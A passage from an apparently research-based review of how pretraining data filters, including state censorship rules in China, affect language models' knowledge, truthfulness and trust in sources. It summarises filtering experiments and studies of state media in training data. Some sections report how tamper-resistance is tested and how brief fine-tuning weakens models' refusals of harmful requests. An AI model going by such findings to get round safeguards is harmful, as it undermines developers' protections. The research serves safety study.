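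Political events only partly fit these assumptions. The name of a particular victim is an arbitrary fact. The approximate scale of a crackdown is less arbitrary, because a model that has read about a curfew, full hospitals and a wave of arrests can infer something about it. The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer and the second term equals 2. It therefore applies better to questions about names, dates and places than to the question of whether soldiers killed anyone.

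Facts that the filter deletes entirely don't count towards the singleton rate. In the example, a filter that removed exactly the 200 singletons would leave 1,800 statements about well-supported facts. The singleton rate would fall to zero, even though the model would learn 200 fewer facts. The theorem weights errors by how often each question occurs in the training data, and users may well ask about the deleted events more often than they appear there. Kalai and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a separate cause of error.

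The bound also doesn't apply to a model trained to abstain. Such a model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, though it is then no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. In a finished chatbot, the rise from 10 to 45 percent might show up as more "I don't know" answers, which an audit that counted only false answers would miss.

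### Ignorance and confident error

If a filter has removed every account of an event and the model guesses, its guesses tend to vary from one attempt to the next when the question has many possible answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

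Deleting text from only one side should make a model's errors more consistent. In the example with 35 documents for account A and 300 for account B, two independent answers would both give account B about 80 percent of the time, whereas two random guesses at a birthday would match about once in 365 tries. If account A is true, the model is mistaken but honest in the narrow sense.

The difference matters for methods that detect errors through inconsistency. Kalai and colleagues had four commercial models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers from every model but also removed some correct ones. The method should work well on scattered guesses but would miss most errors that come from one-sided deletion.

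Complete deletion can cause confident errors too, if the filter selects events by their outcome. Suppose a corpus describes 100 protests, ten of which ended in deaths, and a filter removes every account of those ten. The remaining text describes only protests where nobody died. When asked about a protest it has never read about, a model trained on this text will be nearly certain that nobody died, and it will be wrong about all ten protests that the filter removed.

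### When filtering makes a model more truthful

The same arithmetic supports filtering when the filter tracks truth. Let *t* be the share of documents on a question that give the true answer. The filter wrongly removes a fraction *a* of the true documents and correctly removes a fraction *b* of the false ones. The new share of true documents is

$$t' = \frac{t(1-a)}{t(1-a) + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

This is higher than *t* exactly when *b* is greater than *a*. Equivalently, the share of true documents that the filter removes and the share of false documents that it keeps must add up to less than 100 percent. For a filter that deletes at random, they add up to 100 percent on average, and the expected proportion of true documents does not change.

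This condition should be easy to meet for subjects such as fake cures, where a competent classifier should do much better than chance. The potential benefit is also large, because Krestnikov's results suggest that training alone won't eliminate a consistent falsehood that many documents repeat. But reversing a popular misconception takes a better filter. If 80 percent of documents repeat the misconception and the filter wrongly removes 10 percent of the true ones, it must remove more than 77.5 percent of the false ones for true documents to outnumber them.

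The condition has to hold for each subject separately. Consider a filter that works well on ordinary subjects and removes the true account of one contested event:

| Subject | True documents | False documents | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subjects | 9,000 → 8,550 | 1,000 → 200 | 90% → 98% |
| Contested event | 700 → 35 | 300 → 300 | 70% → 10% |
| Both together | 9,700 → 8,585 | 1,300 → 500 | 88% → 94% |

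The filter removes 62 percent of the false documents in the whole corpus and only 11 percent of the true ones, so it meets the condition. A regulator could correctly report that the filter had raised the share of true documents, even though the model would learn the wrong account of the event. The Chinese standards create this risk because they also cover accurate documents that harm the national image.

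Even a filter that meets the condition on every subject can remove rare facts. If 70 percent of documents are true, a filter that removes half of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones raises the true share to 92 percent. But a fact with two mentions then has a 50 percent chance of dropping to one and a 25 percent chance of disappearing. Kalai and colleagues show that base models hallucinate about rare facts even when their training data contains no errors, so cleaner text does not make up for the lost mentions.

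### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A filter might also affect what a model says about subjects the filter did not target, if models learn general lessons about which sources are reliable. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that accurate sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model can group these sources into a "truthful persona". The model then infers from the context whether a text belongs to that persona and continues the text accordingly. Its truthfulness would therefore depend partly on a persona that applies across many subjects.

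They tested the idea on Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions. Further training on true answers to questions about common misconceptions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 32 to 58 percent. Training on false answers lowered it to 7 percent. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. The harm spread more reliably than the benefit. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false ones cut it to 31 percent.

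Those results come from further training of a finished model. To study pretraining, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from simulated sources. Each arithmetic symbol had a true and a false meaning. When some sources were accurate about all the symbols, the model correctly extended a source's accuracy to a symbol it had never seen that source use. When each source was accurate about different symbols, the model gave false answers even for a source that had been accurate throughout, because the source most similar to it was wrong about the new symbol.

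A filter that excludes whole sources could move a real corpus towards the second arrangement. It might remove newspapers that report accurately on both weather and protests, and keep outlets that are accurate only about the weather. The model would then have less evidence linking accuracy on one subject to accuracy on another. It could also learn that official outlets are usually right and treat their political claims as accurate too. The persona hypothesis allows either outcome.

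*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would track truth. In a collection of news articles, the researchers found that two false event descriptions occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. One false statement in a text is therefore a sign that the next may also be false, and a model that picks up on this predicts the text better.

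In a simplified version, each training sequence contains two facts, which are both correct with probability *ρ* and otherwise both random. When the number of possible answers is very large, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading improves the model's prediction of the second fact by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.47 bits at 90 percent and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. It vanishes when all of them are true. A very good filter could therefore leave a model with little reason to learn what falsehood looks like. The danger may be small in practice, since Ravfogel and colleagues' models learned the distinction even at 99 percent, and their simplest model learned it from true sequences alone. A more flexible model trained only on true sequences learned to ignore the earlier fact, and so could not handle false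 ones.

In this theory, "truth" means the answer that occurs most often in the training data, which is account B after one-sided deletion. The 35 surviving documents that state account A now appear to contain an error, and the model may give less weight to everything else in them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggests a related process, in which a model learns during training which sources to rely on. If a source's learned reliability depends on how well it agrees with the rest of the training data, a one-sided filter would make official sources seem more reliable and their critics less so.

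There are good reasons to doubt that this shows a grasp of truth. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define the persona, and that these might be superficial. The simulated sources were also explicitly labelled, whereas a real model has to infer who wrote a text. Their hypothesis also implies that a model could not generalise to contexts in which it had seen no true statements, so a truthful persona would not help if all the true statements in a context were deleted.

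Style, rather than filtering, could explain why a model favours government statements. Krestnikov cites *Formality is Favored* (2024) for the finding that models trained on conflicting facts favour the version with a more formal style and higher surface quality. Government statements are usually formal, so a model might favour them with or without a filter. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could remove accurate formal text from one corpus and equally accurate informal text from another. If only style matters, models trained on the two corpora should favour different sources.

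Spillover also depends on how much text is removed. Removing 665 documents out of 100 million could hardly change what a model learns about sources in general, but removing whole outlets might. The source-level limits in the Chinese standards are therefore more likely to cause spillover than the removal of individual documents.

### Predictions to test

The predictions below apply to base models, since post-training can change the answers in any row.

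| What the filter removes | Predicted answers | Predicted confidence | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most documents for one account | The other account | High and stable when the question is repeated | The model gives the removed account as often as before |
| The same share of both accounts | The same balance, with more invented details | Unchanged on the main dispute, low on details | Errors about rare details do not increase |
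| Every document on the event | Ignorance, or a guess based on similar events | Low on open questions, sometimes high on yes-or-no questions | The model gives specific true details |
| More of the false text than of the true text on a subject | More truthful answers on that subject | Closer to the true accuracy | The model repeats the falsehood as often as before |
| Whole sources | Changes on unrestricted subjects, in either direction | Uncertain | No change beyond the loss of coverage |

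## Experiments that train models on filtered text

To isolate the effect of a data filter, researchers can train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on a filtered version, with the same architecture and about the same amount of computing. If the two models differ by more than training runs usually vary, the filter is the likely cause. Such experiments are expensive, and the largest models in them have between 1 billion and 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading chatbots. The filters in these experiments have targeted biological threats, medicine, toxic language, websites that object to crawling, and text written after a certain date.

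### Removing knowledge of biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They wanted to know whether a model that anyone can download would still lack knowledge of a dangerous subject after users tampered with the model.

The simplest filter resembles the keyword libraries in the Chinese standards. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and the filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

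The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and bioweapons. Such tests can overstate a model's knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four options gets 46 percent of the original test right. The researchers therefore also had the models score each answer without the other options shown. On this version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology showed no clear loss, although the filter had removed about one document in twelve.

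O'Brien and colleagues then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. At first the two methods worked about equally well. But when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, knowledge of biological threats quickly returned in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the threats themselves, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood.

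The Wikipedia test could help researchers tell missing knowledge from withheld knowledge. If a downloaded Chinese model began to describe the killings of June 1989 after further training on unrelated text, it must already have learned about them. If it still didn't describe them, the knowledge could be missing, or the developer could have suppressed it more thoroughly.

Filtered models are probably less resistant to direct retraining when the missing text concerns a single event. The biology questions cover a broad technical field, whereas a page or two could contain everything a model needs to answer questions about when and where soldiers opened fire.

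O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents, once with subtle errors and once with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject's style to guess better, and that altering documents one at a time did not produce a coherent false belief. An official account that many outlets repeat in the same form is more coherent, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that models learn consistent falsehoods much more readily than random ones. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether propaganda in the training data would give models false beliefs.

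### Removing medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology.

One study compared two kinds of filter for medical text. The first deletes any document that a classifier labels as medical. The second works on individual tokens, so a news story about a drought keeps its text on farming and loses only a sentence about disease. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces each medical token. In a milder version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

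The main result is that the largest model trained with the strict token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The 7,000-fold figure is rough, because the models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, and Rathi and Radford apparently had to extrapolate the trend for unfiltered models to sizes smaller than any they trained.

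On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They lost a little knowledge of biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

A legal rule that excludes whole sources or documents resembles the document filter more, so the 30-fold slowdown is the better guide to its effect. Document filters also miss short passages inside otherwise harmless pages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English pages with occasional French phrases. A few sentences about a banned event, scattered over pages on other topics, could also leave a model with some knowledge of it.

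### Removing toxic text

Filters aimed at toxic language have had less consistent effects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the effect of chance.

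As expected, adding up to 20 percent 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic. But it also made the toxicity easier to correct afterwards, with the best results at around 10 percent. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean more toxic output on one of the two sets of prompts:

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
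| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32 | 29 |
| Training on example answers | 39 | 38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the model trained on 4chan. Weak steering made them only slightly worse.

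Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept *i* as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction shares nothing with any other and 1 if it coincides with another. When a direction is heavily entangled, steering along it also disturbs other concepts. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the internal activity also detected toxic text slightly better after training on 4chan.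 A clean corpus might therefore leave a model with only a vague concept of toxicity, which later training can't easily target.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that deleting harmful text without other changes to the pretraining data could backfire. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. After post-training that included safety examples, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The researchers then briefly trained the models on school mathematics problems, which weakens such refusals. Afterward, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent.

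Adding new text lowered compliance more than deleting text did. A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the context and the risks, and adding these pages to the safest text lowered compliance to 33.6 percent. Made-up conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1 percent, and educational texts on why certain behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent. Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, and steering away from that tag when generating answers, lowered it to 8.4 percent.

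Rewriting can lose facts it is meant to preserve, as the paper's own example shows. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explaining that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history. That passage omits the year, the city and the number of victims, and adds the trees. If a developer rewrote accounts of a crackdown in the same way, a model could learn the approved moral of the event but few of its details.

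### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering worked well for biology and medicine and poorly for toxicity and harmful requests. Most of the apparent conflict between these results disappears once knowledge is separated from propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small part of the corpus, and that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to go along with a request from almost any kind of text because neither depends on precise facts. No single experiment in this group compared the two by removing both a body of knowledge and a propensity from the same corpus.

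The experiments also measured different things. Maini and colleagues counted attempts to comply. A model can attempt to comply with a request for dangerous instructions but produce nonsense, so a filtered model could score badly on their test and still be unable to give an attacker useful information.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with the strict token filter refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it has not. Toxic text, however, mostly consists of familiar words in hurtful combinations, so a model needs examples to recognise it.

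Filtered models can still learn how to respond to the removed subject, but this depends on the filter. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text in their internal activity, but even they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. That could be a problem for a provider in China, which has to refuse some questions about Chinese politics and history and answer others. If the filter removed most of the subject, the model might not be able to tell which questions to refuse, and the provider would need other controls, such as a keyword filter on the service.

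Political censorship targets both knowledge and tendencies. A thorough filter should be able to remove facts such as the date of a massacre and the names of the dead. A tendency to criticise governments is harder to remove, because a model can learn it from essays on any country. If the hypothesis holds, a filtered model that knew nothing of a crackdown might still condemn it when a user described what happened. A developer who wanted to prevent that would have to rely on post-training.

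### Training only on pages whose owners permit it

The tested filter most similar to a legal one concerns copyright. Website owners can publish a file that lists which automated crawlers may collect their pages. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, including pages collected earlier. The filter cut 8 percent of the tokens from an educational web corpus. Many of the most affected sites covered news, science or health.

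Researchers trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, one on 100 billion tokens from the full corpus and the other on 100 billion tokens from the filtered corpus. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.5 percent for the full corpus and 42.8 percent for the filtered one. A third model, trained on the filtered corpus with the pages of 1,158 news publishers also removed, scored 42.6 percent. Removing the news publishers did not lower scores on questions based on fact-checked political claims.

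The researchers attribute this partly to republishing. Documents that shared a 50-token passage with a *New York Times* page made up 0.35 percent of the full corpus and still 0.27 percent of the filtered one, often because other sites had copied the articles. Excluding a source therefore removed much less information than one would expect from the number of pages deleted.

However, the filtered model was worse at rejecting claims that people had altered to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because newspaper articles help models resist falsified facts. In another experiment, they took a model trained on permitted text and added news, medical, or mathematics and science pages from blocked sites late in training. Only the medical pages had a consistent effect. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the model given those pages answered 63.0 percent of one set of biomedical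 questions correctly, compared with 61.4 percent for a model that continued on permitted text only. On 1,000 questions about *New York Times* articles, the model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9 percent correctly and the filtered model 27.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A state filter would probably damage a model's knowledge of a banned event more than crawler blocking does. Site owners block crawlers for reasons that have little to do with any one event, so they remove some copies of a story and leave others. A keyword filter searches every site for the event, so it can remove the other copies too. Fan and colleagues' results apply best to the source-level step in the Chinese standards, where a developer drops a whole website because too much of its content is prohibited. The results suggest that a model's general abilities should survive that step,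 as will much of the news on the dropped sites if other permitted sites carry it.

### Training only on text from before a given date

A date limit comes closer to removing every account of a later event, because nobody could have described it before it happened. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on current web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computing. The old-text model did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The remaining gap could come from a different mix of subjects or from errors in scanning old books, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing facts.

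Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then tested several date-limited models on 1,744 historical events. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Under strict marking an answer needed the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while relaxed marking required only the information. The table gives the results for five models, using the better-scoring version under strict marking where they tested several:

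| Model | Weights | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled, strict (relaxed) | Later events recalled, strict (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% (1.2%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |
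| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The date limits clearly worked, but the column for earlier events shows that TypewriterLM failed to recall most events from before its cutoff, many of which its corpus probably covered. A small model's failure to recall a censored event is therefore poor evidence of a filter unless the model can recall comparable uncensored events.

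A low score for later events does not rule out leaks either. Talkie's strict score after its cutoff rounds to zero, yet its developers found that it had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that sometimes gave the year a journal began. Volumes printed decades later therefore passed the filter. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a project on classical Chinese, reports that the developer of a model limited to text from before 1424 later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 percent of its documents. If specialists with a simple rule and no reason to evade it let such text through, a company that filters for a long and vague list of political risks will probably let more through.

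Both teams also measured how surprising a model finds a description of an event. The measure, bits per byte, is

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the text. A lower value means that the model expected the text more. For the date-limited models, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events. For a modern model that Luo and colleagues used as a baseline, it stayed roughly flat. The method doesn't require the model to answer a question, so it could work on base models. Researchers could compare a model's surprise at an independent account of a contested event and at the official one, provided that the two texts were similar in length and style.

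A series of models with yearly training cutoffs might allow cleaner comparisons. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, lists several such series, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Two neighbouring versions should differ mainly by one year of text, so comparing their answers could show how much a model learns about an event from its first year of coverage.

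### What filtered models say about the removed subject

A model that lacks a fact could say so, guess, or confidently state something false. Most of these experiments can't distinguish these three responses. O'Brien and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues in most of their tests, used questions with a fixed set of answers, so a model had to choose one even if it knew nothing. Li and colleagues measured toxicity, and Maini and colleagues measured compliance. Luo and colleagues counted correct answers, so their scores don't show whether the other responses were refusals or made-up answers.

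Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence. They gave their largest models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. The strict token filter cut correctness to between a tenth and a twentieth of the unfiltered model's. Some answers were irrelevant, some were fluent but false, and others fell into loops, such as one that called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria". Ordinary chat training had not led these models to admit ignorance reliably. They refused consistently only after the researchers taught them to.

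Text that leaks through a filter can make a model's mistakes more convincing. When a version of talkie was asked who was US president in 1936, it correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, whose presidency began after its cutoff. But it said he served until 1937, when he served until 1945, and it dated two 1933 laws to 1935. Ordinary models also get dates wrong, so one answer is weak evidence. But it fits a prediction that follows from Kalai and colleagues' bound on facts that appear only once, which is that a model that has seen little text about a subject will add invented details to a true outline. If a political filter missed a few pages about a crackdown, users might get answers that are right in outline but wrong in the details.

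A more direct test would compare which facts a model gets right with which facts it claims to know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses this method to test models on dated facts. Applied to a filtered model and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text, it would show whether filtering had reduced the model's knowledge, increased its overconfidence, or both. Filtering experiments mostly report accuracy or behaviour and don't measure calibration on the removed subject.

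Filtered models can often use missing facts when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well, but circuit-broken models still had trouble answering. This suggests another way to tell the routes apart. If a model ignores or contradicts a clear account that a user has pasted into the prompt, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

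Talkie could also make limited use of new information. Shown example programs in Python, a language created decades after its cutoff, it sometimes wrote correct one-line programs of its own. In one case it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Rathi and Radford's models did worse with unfamiliar material. They repeated medical terms from the question but almost always used them wrongly. Understanding a supplied fact probably takes some background knowledge, and a model trained without text about a whole field has less of it than a model trained without text about a single event.

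For a chatbot with web search, the filter's effect may therefore depend on the search results. The model can probably report the banned event if the results include an independent account of it, but if they include only state media, the search will supply the official version instead.

### No test of a political filter

No researcher appears to have published an experiment comparing models trained from scratch with and without a political or state-defined filter, although companies may have run such comparisons privately. Researchers have trained existing models further on state news, but this adds text to a model that has already learned from a broad corpus.

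The published experiments remove a subject, a style, a group of websites or a period. None of them deliberately removes one account of an event while keeping a rival account, which theory suggests is the most harmful feature of political filtering. A model trained without independent accounts of a crackdown may still be trained on hundreds of documents that give the official account, and it could repeat that account fluently and with high confidence. Removing medical text does not leave a similarly well-supported set of false claims in the training data, so the poor and erratic medical answers might make censorship look easier to detect than it is.

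These designs have other limits. The models were small, and most of the experiments used little or no post-training. Tests of other subjects were mainly standard benchmarks, which could miss changes in how much a model trusts official sources. The experiments also assume that developers apply the filter as described, so they show what a rule could do, not what Chinese companies have done.

Researchers could start with a corpus that contains two accounts of many events in known proportions. They would remove different shares of one account, train a model on each version, and give all the models the same post-training. They would then measure truthfulness and calibration on the affected events, with and without the missing account in the prompt, and check whether the filtering also changed answers on unrelated subjects. This need not be too expensive, since Li and colleagues trained each of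 their models in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. But a model of that size might recall too few events to show an effect. The researchers would have to use very prominent events, repeat invented ones often enough for a small model to learn them, or pay for a larger model.

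## Studies of censored and state-written text

Censorship and state media shape Chinese text before any developer collects it. Several studies of language technology trained on such text show that a state can influence what the technology learns without a rule on training data. However, most of them measure how favourable an answer is to a government, not whether the answer is true.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

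*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) started this line of research by comparing Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, its counterpart in mainland China. The Great Firewall has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. By 2019, Baidu Baike was 16 times as large. Baidu Baike's staff review every edit before publication, its editors must register under their real names, and its pages on sensitive subjects such as national leaders may cite only government media. The site had no page on the killings of June 1989 and returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create one.

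They compared the two sites through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. An algorithm reads a corpus and assigns similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Other researchers had already run the same algorithm on both encyclopedias. To measure how favourable the associations of a word *t* were, Yang and Roberts calculated

$$s(t, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in A} \cos(t, p) - \operatorname*{mean}_{q \in B} \cos(t, q)$$

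where *A* is a set of positive words, *B* is a set of negative words, and the cosine is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose "election" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones. Its score is then 0.10. If the figures in another corpus are 0.20 and 0.25, the score there is −0.05, and the word has worse associations.

The table gives the difference between the two encyclopedias, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative number means the associations were less favourable in Baidu Baike.

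| Group of words | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General praise against general criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events involving the party | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
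| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Democracy fared worse in Baidu Baike on both measures, and the party fared much better. Freedom fared worse only on the measure built from propaganda themes. For historical events, such as the Cultural Revolution, the differences were small, and the difference in the first column could be due to chance.

Unexpectedly, the last row shows that dissidents had somewhat better general associations in the censored encyclopedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little text about dissidents to create strong associations of any kind. Two thirds of the 18 people in this group had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Censorship can therefore leave a person's name with hardly any associations, which is more like missing knowledge than a hostile account.

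Yang and Roberts then tested whether the differences affected a practical task. They trained three kinds of classifier to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time but different word vectors. Overall accuracy was almost the same. The best classifier was right 82.8 percent of the time with the Baidu Baike vectors and 81.6 percent with the Wikipedia vectors.

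All three kinds of classifier rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively with Baidu Baike vectors than with Wikipedia vectors, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. They showed no consistent difference on headlines about historical events. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a classifier with Wikipedia vectors labelled it positive, but the same classifier with Baidu Baike vectors labelled it negative. The Wikipedia version made mistakes in the other direction, such as labelling a headline that blamed freedom for "cancel culture" as positive.

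A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no reason to avoid the censored encyclopedia. But as Yang and Roberts acknowledge, the comparison doesn't isolate censorship, because the two sites also differ in their contributors and what those contributors know. Word vectors also don't contain factual claims, so the results concern the tone of a corpus more than its truthfulness.

### State-written text in training data

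In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this work to chatbots in six linked studies. They first searched a public training dataset for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects. For this they used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

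The researchers used the Chinese part of CulturaX, which contains nearly 190 million documents from an archive of web pages. They broke every document into overlapping five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two documents with 100 distinct sequences each would reach that threshold if they shared 20. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 86 percent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 percent.

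About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, matched state-coordinated text. By the same method, only 0.13 percent matched Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched state-coordinated text, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. State-coordinated text was therefore most common on subjects where the state promotes an official account.

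Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with state text. Excluding official websites would therefore not be enough to keep Chinese propaganda out of a corpus. A match also isn't evidence of a falsehood, since a scripted report may give the correct date of a party congress.

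### Memorised phrases

Companies seldom disclose what they train commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised state text. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of its characters would produce the real ending.

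Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other web text. One model recited without error a formula about guidance by Xi Jinping's thought, the "four consciousnesses" and the "four confidences".

Set phrases are easier to guess when they can end in only one way. To rule out this explanation, the researchers measured the entropy of each opening, which is zero if there is only one ending and rises as the endings become more varied. The median entropy was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

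These rates don't show how much state text the models were trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise. A model could also learn a slogan from a critical article that quotes it. But the test is strong evidence that Western companies' training data includes Chinese state language. The researchers have since tested newer models, and *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project website, reports higher rates for newer and larger ones.

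### Further training on state news

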